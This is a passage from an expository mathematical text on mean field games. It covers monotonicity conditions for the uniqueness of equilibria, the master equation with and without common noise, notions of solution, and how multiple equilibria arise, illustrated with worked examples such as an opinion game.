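In a small example, each player starts at 0 and moves without noise for one unit of time, with a running cost of half the square of her speed and a final cost of $-|x|$. Moving left or right at speed 1 gives the minimum total cost, $-\tfrac12$. The final cost does not depend on the population's distribution, so it satisfies the condition with equality. Yet any division of the population between left and right is an equilibrium, and all these equilibria have the same value function.

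Guo and Laurière prove a discrete-time version of the theorem for games in which the crowd affects rewards but not the probabilities of moving between states. Under a strict form of the condition, all equilibria have the same population flow, though the equilibrium policies can still differ in states that nobody reaches.

### When players want to be alike

The condition fails when people prefer to do what others do. Suppose each player chooses $a=+1$ or $a=-1$ and has cost $-a\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the population's average choice. Like the choice between apples and bananas, this game has three equilibria. In two of them, everyone makes the same choice, and each player's cost is $-1$ but would rise to $+1$ if they deviated. In the third, the population splits evenly, so $\bar a=0$ and both choices have cost $0$, which leaves everyone worse off than in the other two.

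For two populations with average choices $\bar a$ and $\bar a'$, the Lasry–Lions integral is $-(\bar a-\bar a')^2$. It is negative whenever the averages differ and equals $-4$ for the two unanimous populations. If the cost were $+a\bar a$, so that people preferred to be in the minority, the integral would be $(\bar a-\bar a')^2$ and the even split would be the only equilibrium.

Network effects work the same way. A messaging service becomes more useful to a person as more of her friends join it, so it becomes more attractive as its share of the population rises, which is the opposite of what the condition requires.

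Guo and Laurière give an example with a herd that gathers to avoid predators. An animal at location $i$ earns $r^i$ if the whole herd is there. Their model uses rewards instead of costs, so the corresponding expression should be negative, but for two herds gathered at different locations $i$ and $j$ it is $r^i+r^j$, which is positive. In the one-step version of the game, the herd can even gather at the less safe of two locations, because an animal that leaves alone for the safer one earns nothing.

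### Short horizons and noise

Even when players want to be alike, a game may have only one equilibrium if they have little time to move. In one coordination game, players move along a line, such as a scale of political opinion. Each player starts at 0 and chooses a velocity, which adds a cost of half its square per unit of time. The final cost is $-k\,c\,x$, where $x$ is the player's own final position and $c$ is the average of $\tanh(X_T)$ over the population's final positions $X_T$. The function $\tanh$ rises from $-1$ on the far left to $1$ on the far right, so $c$ measures which side the population is on, and $k$ measures how strongly players want to join it.

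Given $c$, the best velocity is the constant $kc$, so the population's average final position is $M=kTc$. Matching the forecast to the outcome gives

$$M=kT\;\mathbb E\big[\tanh(M+\sigma\sqrt T\,Z)\big],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Without noise this is $M=kT\tanh M$. If $kT\le1$, the only solution is $M=0$. If $kT=2$, there are also solutions at about $1.92$ and $-1.92$, in which everyone goes the same way because everyone expects it. With a shorter horizon, people would not get far enough to make such a forecast come true.

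The repeated-substitution argument already showed that short games with smooth coefficients have a single equilibrium. *Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations* (Mou, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) extends short-horizon results that don't assume monotonicity to games in which players control their own noise and to games with one influential major player.

The time horizon may have to be very short, though. A discrete-time theorem by Guo and Laurière requires the best response to be unique and not to react too strongly to the population flow. With two states, two actions, transitions that don't depend on the population, and decisions at times 0 to 3, the best-response policy must change by less than one eighty-fifth as much as the flow. Each further time step makes this bound about four times smaller. Best responses in finite games usually change abruptly, as in the two-road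 game, so few such games meet the requirement.

Independent noise can also restore uniqueness, but only if it weakens the crowd's response to a common change in drift. In the opinion game with $k=2$ and $T=1$, random shocks scatter people across the scale, so the average of $\tanh(X_T)$ responds less sharply when everyone drifts to one side. The three equilibria merge into one when $\sigma$ reaches about 1.34. If the cost is changed slightly, so that $c$ is $\tanh$ of the average position instead of the average of $\tanh$, the shocks cancel out in the average. The equation is then $M=kT\tanh M$ however strong the shocks are, so they no longer restore uniqueness.

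### Displacement monotonicity

A different condition works over any horizon and does not need noise. A cost $G$ is *displacement monotone* if, for all random positions $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ with finite variance,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(D_xG(\xi_1,\mathcal L(\xi_1))-D_xG(\xi_2,\mathcal L(\xi_2))\big)\cdot(\xi_1-\xi_2)\Big]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The two variables pair each player in one population with a counterpart in another. The condition requires that, on average, a counterpart who is further to the right has a higher marginal cost of moving right. Mou and Zhang (2022), in *Mean Field Game Master Equations with Anti-monotonicity Conditions*, trace the condition to Saran Ahuja, who used it in 2016, under the name "weak monotonicity", to show that certain games with common noise have exactly one equilibrium over a horizon of any length.

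The proof follows one player's position $X$ and marginal cost $Y$ in two equilibria, with the same starting position and the same shocks in both. For the quadratic cost of movement, $dX=-Y\,dt+\sigma\,dW$, so the shocks cancel in $X^1-X^2$, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb E\big[(X^1-X^2)\cdot(Y^1-Y^2)\big]=-\mathbb E|Y^1-Y^2|^2-\mathbb E\big[(D_xF^1-D_xF^2)\cdot(X^1-X^2)\big].$$

Here $F^1$ and $F^2$ are the running costs in the two equilibria. As with $D(t)$, the expectation on the left starts at zero, never rises and does not end below zero. So $Y^1=Y^2$ at all times, and the player moves identically in both equilibria. Because the shocks cancel, the argument holds whether they are strong, weak or absent.

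Mou and Zhang compare the two conditions on the cost

$$G(x,m)=\tfrac{a_0}{2}x^2+a_1x\bar m,$$

where $\bar m$ is the population's average position. The Lasry–Lions integral is $a_1(\bar m-\bar m')^2$, so that condition requires only $a_1\ge0$. Displacement monotonicity requires $a_0\ge0$ and $a_0+a_1\ge0$. With $a_0=1$ and $a_1=-\tfrac12$, only displacement monotonicity holds. With $a_0=-1$ and $a_1=1$, only Lasry–Lions monotonicity holds. Neither condition therefore implies the other.

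In the first case players are drawn towards the crowd, but each is pulled more strongly towards zero. Displacement monotonicity therefore allows some imitation, if the players' own costs are convex enough to outweigh it. The cost $-a\bar a$ in the coordination game has no such convex term. In the second case a player wants to be as far as possible from the average. Lasry–Lions monotonicity permits this because it does not restrict costs that are independent of the crowd. Displacement monotonicity does restrict such costs, and excludes the final cost $-|x|$. It would also exclude the costs of a traveller who likes two distant towns but nothing in between.

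Mou, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Second-order monotonicity conditions and mean field games with volatility control*, explain that for potential games, Lasry–Lions monotonicity means that the potential is convex along mixtures of distributions, and displacement monotonicity means that it is convex along displacements. Suppose everyone is at home in one distribution and at work in another. Halfway between the two, a mixture has half the people at home and half at work, whereas a displacement has everyone halfway along the road. Displacement convexity comes from the theory of optimal transport.

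The newer condition also admits games in which the crowd affects the cost of movement. According to *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021), until recently mathematicians could prove uniqueness over arbitrary horizons essentially only for separable Hamiltonians with Lasry–Lions monotonicity, at least when the costs depend smoothly on the whole distribution. *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* (2021) treats non-separable Hamiltonians. The *master equation* is a single equation for the equilibrium cost as a function of time, a player's own state and the population distribution. If it has a smooth solution with bounded derivatives, the game has exactly one equilibrium, so many uniqueness results consist of showing that such a solution exists.

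### Conditions for other kinds of game

Mou and Zhang's *anti-monotonicity* reverses the inequalities. They illustrate it with the equation $f(x)=x$, where $f$ is a function of one variable. The equation has exactly one solution if $f$ is decreasing, which corresponds to the usual monotonicity conditions, or if the slope of $f$ is always at least $1+\varepsilon$. Between these cases, it can have no solution or several. In the quadratic family above, suitable constants make the cost anti-monotone for all $a_0$ and $a_1$ between $-1$ and $0$. When both equal $-\tfrac12$, the cost violates the two older conditions because players are pushed outwards and attracted to the crowd.

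The result requires the dynamics to pull each player back towards the middle strongly enough to outweigh the other effects. This is a strong restriction, and it excludes the basic game in which players choose their velocity freely, because that game has no such pull.

Graber and Mészáros add two more conditions and show by examples that none of the four they study implies another. One of them suits markets, where the crowd often matters only through a total or a price. Graber and Matter (2024), in *New Uniqueness Results For A Mean Field Game Of Controls*, apply it to producers who compete in selling an exhaustible resource. Guess the path $Q(t)$ of total output, let every producer respond optimally, and subtract the resulting output from the guess. The difference is the *error map* $E[Q]$, and an equilibrium is a guess with no error. If

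$$\langle E[Q_1]-E[Q_2],\,Q_1-Q_2\rangle>0$$

for every two different guesses, at most one of them can have zero error. Graber and Matter prove this inequality for a class of costs that includes examples satisfying neither Lasry–Lions nor displacement monotonicity. However, they leave out boundaries and constraints on the state, so their model does not deal with what happens when a producer's reserves run out.

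Competition of this kind is a *game of controls*, in which costs depend on what the others are doing as well as on where they are. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Well-posedness for Master Equations of Mean Field Games of Controls*, prove that the master equation has a unique solution over any horizon under Lasry–Lions monotonicity or a weakened form of displacement monotonicity, assuming that the matching of states and actions at each moment behaves well. Jackson and Mészáros (2026), in *Unconditional Well-posedness of the Master Equation for Monotone Mean Field Games of Controls*, derive that good behaviour from conditions on the costs alone. They also allow displacement monotonicity to fail by a limited amount. The master equation then has a unique solution over a horizon whose length depends only on that amount, and if displacement monotonicity holds in full, the horizon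 can be any length.

In other games players control their own noise, as when an investor chooses how much risk to take. The HJB equation then depends non-linearly on the second derivatives of $u$, and the usual conditions do not control how these derivatives respond to the crowd. Mou and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore uses *second-order monotonicity*, which constrains how costs respond when players spread out as well as when they shift. For sufficiently smooth costs, the second-order Lasry–Lions condition is equivalent to the ordinary one, because integration by parts turns a change in spread into a shift. Mou and colleagues use this condition to solve the master equation over any horizon for separable Hamiltonians.

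The second-order displacement condition is strictly stronger than the ordinary one. For example, the cost $\sin(x)$ times the population average of $\cos$, plus $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}x^2$, is displacement monotone when $\kappa\ge2$ but fails the second-order condition for every $\kappa$. According to Mou and colleagues, *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone mean field games with controlled volatility* (2023) instead uses a strict form of ordinary displacement monotonicity together with an extra convexity condition on the states and controls.

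### Do the conditions exclude too much?

One objection to this approach is that the conditions exist to make proofs work and that they rule out many economic and social models. Graber and Mészáros describe Lasry–Lions monotonicity as inspired by multiplying the two equations by each other's unknowns and integrating by parts. Each condition is sufficient for uniqueness in its own setting, but none is necessary.

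Some games in which people dislike crowds still do not satisfy the Lasry–Lions condition. In Guo and Laurière's traffic model, congestion lengthens the wait on a road and so changes the transition probabilities, which their uniqueness theorem does not allow. Or suppose a resident's cost is her sensitivity to noise, $\varphi(x)$, times the population average of the noise people make, $\psi$. For any two distributions of residents, the Lasry–Lions integral is then the difference in average sensitivity times the difference in average noise. This is non-negative for every pair of distributions essentially only if $\varphi$ and $\psi$ rise and fall together, a point that Mou and colleagues make with a cost of the same form. There is no obvious reason why residents who are more sensitive to noise would also make more of it.

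The usual reply is that many of the excluded models describe situations that really do have several equilibria. Any of several messaging services might become the one everyone uses, for example, and a theory of network effects that always predicted a single outcome would fail to explain this. The equilibria of *submodular* games, in which a rise in other people's states strengthens the incentive to raise one's own, often have an orderly structure. Mou and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a proof that the master equation for an extended class of these games has a highest and a lowest solution, so solutions are not generally unique over long horizons. The two unanimous outcomes of the coordination game are extremes of this kind.

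The reply is right about some games and wrong about others, and the Lasry–Lions condition does not distinguish between them. Add a private preference for $+1$ to the coordination game, making the cost $-a\bar a-ha$. With $h=1.5$, everyone prefers $+1$ whatever the others do, so there is one equilibrium. With $h=0.5$, there are three, with averages of $1$, $-1$ and $-0.5$. Yet the integral is $-(\bar a-\bar a')^2$ in both cases, because the private preference cancels when the costs under two distributions are subtracted. Passing the test guarantees one equilibrium if the other premises of the proof hold, but a game that fails may have one or several, so the modeller has to study its best responses directly, as Graber and Matter do for their producers.

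If a game does have several equilibria, the model needs something more to predict which one occurs, such as the population's history or a shared expectation. Alternatively, the modeller can report all of them. Mou and Zhang mention work by Iseri and Zhang that replaces the single value of a game with the set of its values over all equilibria.

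## The master equation

The HJB and Fokker–Planck equations describe the equilibrium that starts from one initial distribution $m_0$. Suppose commuters have solved them for an ordinary Tuesday, but a burst water main keeps a district at home until 7.15. Traffic no longer matches their forecast, so their policy is no longer optimal, and they have to solve both equations again from the new distribution. If snow or rain disturbs the whole population at random, they would have to do this continually, and each new forecast would still leave out future disturbances.

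Cardaliaguet and colleagues note two other limitations of the pair of equations. It does not cover games between one large player and many small ones, and before their work nobody had used it to establish a clear connection with the Nash system of the $N$-player game. In a 2015–2016 seminar, Cardaliaguet explains that this connection is not obvious because the functions in the Nash system depend on the positions of all the players, while $u$ depends on the position of only one, and because $m_0$ does not appear in the Nash system. As a remedy, Lions proposed in his lectures at the Collège de France the master equation, which covers every starting distribution at once.

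For a starting time $t_0$ and a distribution $m_0$, let $(u,m)$ solve the two equations from that start, and define

$$U(t_0,x,m_0)=u(t_0,x).$$

This is the equilibrium cost from $t_0$ onwards to a player at $x$ when the population has distribution $m_0$. Lacker stresses that the definition makes sense only if there is exactly one equilibrium from each starting time and distribution. Uniqueness can fail in the version of the opinion game where a player's final cost is $-k\,x\tanh(q)$, with $x$ her final position and $q$ the population's average final position. With $k=2$, one unit of time left, no noise and everyone else at 0, there are equilibria in which the crowd goes right, goes left or stays. A player at $x=1$ has a cost of about $-3.75$ if the crowd goes right, $0.08$ if it goes left and $0$ if it stays, so $U$ would need three values at the same point.

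If the equilibrium is unique, then along its flow

$$u(t,x)=U(t,x,m(t)).$$

If players have followed an equilibrium until time $t$, continuing with it is the unique equilibrium of the game that starts at $t$ from $m(t)$. The equilibrium value for a player in state $x$ at time $t$ is therefore $U(t,x,m(t))$. The master equation is derived by differentiating this identity in time, which requires a derivative of $U$ with respect to a distribution.

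### Derivatives with respect to a distribution

There are two ways to change a distribution slightly. One is to replace a small share $h$ of the population with people drawn from another distribution $m'$. The *flat derivative* of a function $U$ of distributions is the function $\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)$ for which

$$\frac{d}{dh}\Big|_{h=0}U\big((1-h)m+hm'\big)=\int\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)\,d(m'-m)(y)$$

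for every $m'$. Adding a constant to it changes nothing, because $m'-m$ has total weight zero, so the usual convention makes its average over $m$ equal to zero.

A simple example is the population's average position $A(m)=\int y\,dm(y)$. Mixing in a share $h$ of $m'$ changes it by $h\int y\,d(m'-m)$, so its flat derivative is $y$, or $y-A(m)$ with the convention. If commuters are on average 10 km from the city and newcomers at 30 km replace 1% of them, the average rises by $0.01\times(30-10)=0.2$ km.

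The other way is to move people from where they are. The *intrinsic derivative* is the gradient of the flat derivative in $y$:

$$D_mU(m,y)=D_y\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y).$$

If the people at each place $y$ move by a small amount $h\varphi(y)$, then $U$ changes at the rate $\int D_mU(m,y)\cdot\varphi(y)\,dm(y)$ per unit of $h$. The average position $A$ has $D_mA=1$, since moving everyone by a metre moves the average by a metre. For the variance, $D_m$ is $2(y-A(m))$, so pushing people outwards raises the variance more if they are already far from the average.

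The empirical distribution $m^N$ of $N$ players gives each player a weight of $1/N$. Lacker proves that the gradient of $U(m^N)$ with respect to the position $x_j$ of player $j$ is $\frac1N D_mU(m^N,x_j)$. The intrinsic derivative $D_mU$ is therefore the effect of moving one player, multiplied by the number of players.

### Differentiating along the flow

The left side of $u(t,x)=U(t,x,m(t))$ changes in time at the rate $\partial_tu$. The right side changes because time passes and because the population moves:

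$$\partial_tu=\partial_tU+\int\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(t,x,m,y)\,\partial_tm(t,y)\,dy .$$

The Fokker–Planck equation gives $\partial_tm=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta m+\operatorname{div}(m\,D_pH(y,Du))$. After integration by parts the derivatives fall on $\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}$, and its gradient is $D_mU$:

$$\partial_tu=\partial_tU+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\int\operatorname{div}_yD_mU\,dm(y)-\int D_mU\cdot D_pH(y,D_xU(t,y,m))\,dm(y).$$

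The HJB equation gives a second expression for the same rate, $\partial_tu=-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta_xU+H(x,D_xU)-F(x,m)$. Setting the two equal produces the master equation without common noise:

$$\begin{aligned}-\partial_tU&-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta_xU+H(x,D_xU)-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\int\operatorname{div}_yD_mU(t,x,m,y)\,dm(y)\\&+\int D_mU(t,x,m,y)\cdot D_pH\big(y,D_xU(t,y,m)\big)\,dm(y)=F(x,m),\end{aligned}$$

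with $U(T,x,m)=G(x,m)$. The game can start at any time and from any distribution, so the equation holds for all $t$, $x$ and $m$.

The first three terms and $F$ are the HJB equation again and describe the player's own optimisation and noise. The two integrals describe how her cost changes because of everyone else. The first accounts for the independent shocks that spread the others out. The second accounts for their deliberate movement. Players at $y$ move with velocity $-D_pH(y,D_xU(t,y,m))$, and $D_mU(t,x,m,y)$ is the effect of that movement on a player at $x$. If cars at the next junction are about to join her queue, her remaining cost rises even though she has not moved.

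Delarue warns in his slides that the master equation is not an HJB equation. It minimises only over the player's own velocity, whereas an HJB equation for the planner's cost would minimise over the movement of the whole distribution. Lacker says the equation is hard to analyse because one of its variables is a distribution, because it is non-linear in the derivatives of $U$, and because it is non-local, meaning that the equation at $x$ contains the gradient of $U$ at every other place $y$ where there are players.

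The last sum in the Nash system, over the other players $j$, has the same meaning as the second integral. If $v^i$ has the form $U(t,x_i,m^{N,i})$, each gradient $D_{x_j}v^i$ equals $\frac{1}{N-1}D_mU$, so the sum of these $N-1$ terms is an average over the population. Cardaliaguet and colleagues therefore derive the master equation informally by inserting that form into the Nash system and dropping terms of order $1/N$.

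### The two equations as characteristics

The method of *characteristics* solves certain partial differential equations by following their solutions along paths, on which they reduce to ordinary equations. The pair of ordinary equations with conditions at opposite ends,

$$\dot x=-y,\quad\dot y=0,\qquad y(T)=g(x(T)),$$

shows the method on a small scale. Let $V(t,x)$ be the value of $y$ for a path that is at $x$ at time $t$. Since $y$ stays constant while $x$ moves at speed $-V$, differentiating $y=V(t,x(t))$ gives

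$$\partial_tV-V\,\partial_xV=0,\qquad V(T,x)=g(x).$$

When $g(x)=x$, the solution is $V(t,x)=x/(1+T-t)$. This function gives the answer for every starting point, whereas solving the original pair of equations gives the answer for only one starting point at a time.

The HJB and Fokker–Planck equations are related to the master equation in the same way. Here the path is the population flow $m(t)$, and the calculation carries the entire function $u(t,\cdot)$ along it. We can find $U$ at one distribution just by solving the two equations starting from that distribution.

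Conversely, a smooth $U$ reduces the forward-backward system to an initial value problem. Substituting $D_xU(t,x,m(t))$ for $Du(t,x)$ in the Fokker–Planck equation gives an equation for $m$ alone, which can be solved forward from $m_0$. A player no longer needs to forecast the flow. She observes the current distribution $m$ and moves with velocity $-D_pH(x,D_xU(t,x,m))$, even if the distribution has not evolved as expected.

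This also explains why a smooth solution with bounded derivatives rules out a second equilibrium. For any equilibrium $(u,m)$, let $w(t,x)=u(t,x)-U(t,x,m(t))$, which is zero at time $T$. Subtracting the equations for $u(t,x)$ and $U(t,x,m(t))$ leaves only terms that vanish when $Dw$ does, so, working backward from $T$, $w$ is zero at all times. Every equilibrium from $m_0$ therefore uses the same policy and has the same flow.

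### What common noise adds

Suppose that a second Brownian motion $W^0$, with strength $\sigma_0$, pushes all players in the same direction:

$$dX_t=a_t\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t+\sigma_0\,dW^0_t .$$

Independent shocks average out over a large population, but this one does not. The flow is now random, and $m_t$ is the distribution of a player's state given the common shocks so far. With $v_t$ as an additional unknown, the two equations become

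$$\begin{aligned}d_tu_t&=\Big[-\tfrac{\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2}{2}\Delta u_t+H(x,Du_t)-F(x,m_t)-\sigma_0^2\operatorname{div}v_t\Big]dt+\sigma_0\,v_t\cdot dW^0_t,\\ d_tm_t&=\Big[\tfrac{\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2}{2}\Delta m_t+\operatorname{div}\big(m_tD_pH(x,Du_t)\big)\Big]dt-\sigma_0\operatorname{div}(m_t\,dW^0_t).\end{aligned}$$

The process $v_t$ measures how much the value at a fixed place changes with each new common shock. It plays the same role as $Z$ in the forward-backward equations for a single player. Cardaliaguet and colleagues identify it as $v_t(x)=\int D_mU(t,x,m_t,y)\,dm_t(y)$, which is the effect on a player at $x$ of shifting all the other players.

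$U$ itself is not random. As Delarue notes, the common shocks make $u$ and $m$ random, but the rule that connects them stays the same. The master equation only gains the following terms on its left side:

$$-\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\Big[\Delta_xU+2\int\operatorname{div}_xD_mU\,dm(y)+\int\operatorname{div}_yD_mU\,dm(y)+\iint\operatorname{Tr}D^2_{mm}U\,dm(y)\,dm(y')\Big].$$

If the player and the whole population shift by the same vector $z$, the bracket is the Laplacian of $U$ in $z$ at $z=0$. The first term comes from the player's shift, the second from the player and the population moving together, and the last two from the population's shift. The double integral contains $D^2_{mm}U$, a second derivative with respect to the distribution, which does not appear in the equation without common noise.

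Economists need this form of the equation for models with aggregate shocks, such as a recession that affects all households. Cardaliaguet and colleagues compare $\sigma_0$ with the intensity of these shocks in the work of Per Krusell and Anthony Smith.

### When a smooth solution exists

For years mathematicians mostly handled the master equation formally, as in the derivation above, which assumes that $U$ has all the derivatives it needs. A *classical solution* is a function that has these derivatives, all continuous, and satisfies the equation everywhere. Cardaliaguet and colleagues proved that exactly one exists, over a horizon of any length and with or without common noise, under these assumptions:

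- The Hamiltonian is separable, smooth and strictly convex in $p$, and its slope is bounded.
- Noise acts on each player in every direction.
- $F$ and $G$ satisfy Lasry–Lions monotonicity and depend smoothly on the player's position and on the distribution, with more derivatives required if there is common noise.
- Positions are periodic, as on a ring road, so that there is no boundary.

The proof reuses $D(t)=\int(u_1-u_2)(m_1-m_2)\,dx$ from the uniqueness theorem, but the two starting populations now differ slightly, so $D$ starts from a small number instead of zero. Because monotonicity prevents $D$ from rising, the velocities of the two populations can differ only a little in total. The populations therefore stay close, and $U$ changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two starting distributions. The proof then differentiates the HJB and Fokker–Planck equations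 with respect to $m_0$, which gives a linear pair of equations whose solution gives $\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}$. Monotonicity keeps that solution bounded too.

Common noise made the proof much longer. The unknown becomes a family of flows, one for each sequence of common shocks. This family is too large for the compactness argument, so Schauder's theorem no longer applies. Cardaliaguet and colleagues instead used a continuation method, which starts from a solvable problem and moves step by step to the one of interest.

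Some of these assumptions are mainly technical. The bounded-slope assumption excludes even $H=|p|^2/2$, and Cardaliaguet calls it a very strong condition, but the 2015 paper notes that without common noise it is enough to bound the gradient of $u$ in some other way. The smoothness of $F$ is a more serious limitation. The congestion cost $c\,m(x)$ depends on the density at a single point, which is undefined if, for example, half the population is at that point. Cardaliaguet writes that for such costs it is not even clear what the master equation means. The theorem does cover congestion if drivers respond to the density averaged over a short stretch of road.

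Bansil and colleagues (2023), in *Global Well-Posedness of Displacement Monotone Degenerate Mean Field Games Master Equations*, explain that without noise on each player, Lasry–Lions monotonicity is in general not enough for a classical solution unless the costs satisfy a stronger convexity condition. One example has the final cost $-\log\cosh x$, a smooth version of $-|x|$, and lets players choose their velocity at the usual quadratic cost. Lasry–Lions monotonicity holds with equality, as it does for $-|x|$. But when more than one unit of time remains, a player at 0 does equally well by going left or right, and $U$ has a corner there.

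Displacement monotonicity rules out this final cost. Under that condition, Bansil and colleagues constructed classical solutions over any time horizon when players have no individual noise.

Liu and colleagues describe the strategy of *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* in three steps. The first is to show that if the final cost is monotone, $U(t,\cdot,\cdot)$ is monotone at all earlier times. The second is to use this to bound how fast $U$ can change with the distribution. The third is to build the solution backward, one interval at a time. A classical solution exists on a short interval before $T$, and its value at the beginning of that interval can serve as the final cost for the interval before it. The length of each interval depends on how sensitive its final cost is to the distribution, so without the bound the intervals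 might shrink too quickly to reach time 0. The bound allows intervals of a fixed length, which cover the whole horizon.

### New constructions in 2026

The short pieces themselves need a proof, and games outside the standard form used to require a new one each time. In 2026, Mou and colleagues gave a general proof that applies whenever a forward-backward system of McKean–Vlasov type describes the equilibrium. They express $D_mU$ through a second system of the same type with more components. Applying the result to that system gives the next derivative, and so on, for as many derivatives as the costs and dynamics have.

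Applying this theorem only requires finding a suitable system, but this is difficult when players control their own noise. The equilibrium then depends on the second derivative of the value function, and the standard system contains only the value function and its first derivative. Mou and colleagues add the second derivative as another unknown. A game with one large player has two master equations, one for that player and one for the small players, and each contains the solution of the other.

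A different obstacle arises in games of controls. For example, a producer's best output depends on the price, which depends on everyone's output at the same moment. Writing down the master equation therefore requires that, at each moment, there is exactly one joint distribution of states and actions in which every action is a best response to that distribution. This distribution enters the Hamiltonian, so it must also vary smoothly.

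Jackson and Mészáros, who derive this smoothness from the costs alone, build $U$ from the Nash systems for finitely many players, without using characteristics. In the finite game, the matching problem concerns a list of $N$ actions. Monotone costs guarantee that, for all large $N$, it has one solution, which depends smoothly on the players' states and marginal costs. Jackson and Mészáros then bound the derivatives of the players' value functions, showing that the effect of moving another player shrinks as $N$ grows, at a rate that holds for all large $N$. By compactness, a subsequence of the $N$-player value functions then converges, and its limit satisfies the master equation. The argument needs noise on each player and allows common noise of constant strength. Most earlier proofs established that $U$ exists first, and mathematicians then used it to study finite games.

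### Costs with corners

A classical solution also needs smooth costs. Suppose that at the final time $T$ a city charges residents in proportion to their own emissions, at a rate equal to the excess of average emissions over a limit, and nothing below it. This cost satisfies Lasry–Lions monotonicity because the rate never falls as the average rises. But the rate has a corner at the limit, so the cost has no derivative there with respect to the distribution, and neither does $U$ at time $T$.

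Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Master Equations for Mean Field Game of Controls*, replace smoothness in the distribution with a weaker requirement. When the distribution changes, the data of the game may change by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. The emissions charge meets this requirement if the emissions function is well behaved. To define a *weak solution*, they differentiate the HJB equation once in $x$, multiply it by smooth test functions and integrate by parts, so that derivatives fall on the test functions instead of on the unknown. They prove that exactly one weak solution exists over any horizon under Lasry–Lions monotonicity or a weakened form of displacement monotonicity.

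Several other definitions of a solution already existed. A *good solution* is the limit of classical solutions for smoothed versions of the costs. A *Lipschitz solution* is a function that solves the linear equation obtained by substituting that same function into the crowd's velocity in the master equation. Li and colleagues show that both definitions, as well as *weak viscosity* and *monotone* solutions, agree with their own under suitable assumptions. For monotone solutions, they show this only when common noise is the only source of randomness. When these conditions hold, a modeller can use whichever definition is easiest to check.

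### When there are several equilibria

None of these notions provides a way to choose between equilibria. They allow solutions with corners, but the monotonicity conditions still ensure that there is only one equilibrium. If there are several, Li and colleagues call the master equation ill-posed.

The opinion game shows how a solution breaks down. Given the crowd's average final position $M$, a player's marginal cost of position is $-k\tanh M$ at all times, so it is the same for everyone. Write it as $V(t,q)$, where $q$ is the population's current average. The average moves at speed $-V$, and $V$ stays constant along the way, so

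$$\partial_tV-V\,\partial_qV=0,\qquad V(T,q)=-k\tanh q .$$

This is the equation from the small example, but with a final condition that decreases instead of increasing. Following the characteristics backward from $T$, a final average $M$ leads to the average $q=M-k(T-t)\tanh M$ at time $t$. As long as $k(T-t)<1$, different final averages lead to different values of $q$. For $k=2$, the slope of $V$ at $q=0$ is $-4$ when 0.25 units of time remain, $-10$ when 0.4 remain and $-100$ when 0.49 remain. The slope becomes infinite when 0.5 units remain, and at earlier times the characteristics cross. When one unit remains, every average between about $-0.53$ and $0.53$ has three equilibria.

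Such a breakdown is called a *shock*, as in gas dynamics. Cardaliaguet expects shocks in finite time whenever $F$ or $G$ is not monotone. Individual noise does not generally prevent them. Delarue explains that this noise smooths $U$ in the player's position $x$ but not in the distribution. Its effect on the crowd enters the master equation through a first derivative in $m$, which moves the distribution along a definite path instead of averaging over neighbouring distributions. In this version of the opinion game, the individual noise cancels in $q$, so it has no effect on $V$.

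Common noise averages over neighbouring distributions. In the opinion game it adds $\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\partial_{qq}V$ to the left side of the equation for $V$, and the equation then has exactly one bounded smooth solution for any $\sigma_0>0$ and any horizon. As $\sigma_0$ shrinks to zero, this solution approaches one with a jump at $q=0$. A population whose average is slightly to one side of 0 goes to that side. A population with an average of exactly 0 goes either way with equal probability, and the equilibrium in which it stays in the middle disappears. But a common shock shifts a population without changing its shape, so it may not restore uniqueness in games where the shape matters.

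Potential games offer another way to choose. Let $\mathcal V(t,m)$ be the lowest value of the potential that a planner could achieve from $m$. Cardaliaguet and colleagues show that, in their setting and without common noise, the flat derivative of $\mathcal V$ is $U$. The minimum exists even when there are several equilibria, so $\mathcal V$ can still serve as a starting point, and Li and colleagues point to potential games as a case where the master equation has a well-posedness theory without monotonicity. The natural selection is the equilibrium that minimises the potential. The opinion game is of this type, and from an average $q$ the planner minimises

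$$\frac{(M-q)^2}{2(T-t)}-k\log\cosh M .$$

For $q\neq0$, $M$ has the same sign as $q$ at the minimum, so this selection agrees with the one from vanishing common noise. At $q=0$ two minimisers tie if enough time remains. But neither argument shows that players would coordinate this way. The original game has no planner and no common shocks, and a crowd whose average is slightly to the right could still go left if everyone expected it to.

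### An unknown with infinitely many variables

The master equation is often impractical to solve directly because its unknown, $U$, depends on the distribution of the whole population. Suppose a road is divided into 100 positions and the share of commuters at each is recorded to the nearest per cent. There are about $4.5\times10^{58}$ such distributions, and a table of $U$ would need an entry for each one at every position and time. For one starting distribution and 1,000 time steps, $u$ and $m$ together need only about 200,000 numbers. Solving the two equations for $u$ and $m$ is therefore more practical when only the equilibrium from a known start is needed and there is no common noise. A player who uses $U$ also has to observe how the whole population is distributed.

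Without common noise, nobody has to compute the whole table. Solving the two equations from an unexpected distribution gives $U$ at exactly that distribution, which is all the commuters need after the burst water main. This helps much less with common noise, because the two equations then have random solutions and a numerical method has to account for all the ways future shocks might move the population. Much of the usefulness of $U$ is theoretical in any case, since its derivatives give error bounds for games with finitely many players.

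The equation becomes manageable when the distribution matters only through a few numbers. Delarue gives an example with common noise in which each player's costs are quadratic in her own position and control but depend on the population's average $q$ in a possibly non-linear way. Her marginal cost is then $x+v(t,q)$, where $v$ solves a partial differential equation in $t$ and $q$ that is easy to solve numerically. The opinion game simplifies in the same way. This reduction depends on the form of the costs and dynamics. In a traffic model where delays depend on the density along the whole road, the average position of the cars is not enough, because a smooth flow and two separate jams can have the same average.

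## A linear-quadratic game solved in full

A game is *linear-quadratic* if the players' states change at rates that are linear in the states and actions, and all costs are quadratic. Many such games have explicit solutions, so a single example can show equilibrium, uniqueness and the master equation in formulas and numbers. Let $N$ players move along a line, each trying to stay near the average position without moving too fast. Player $i$ chooses her velocity $a^i$, and

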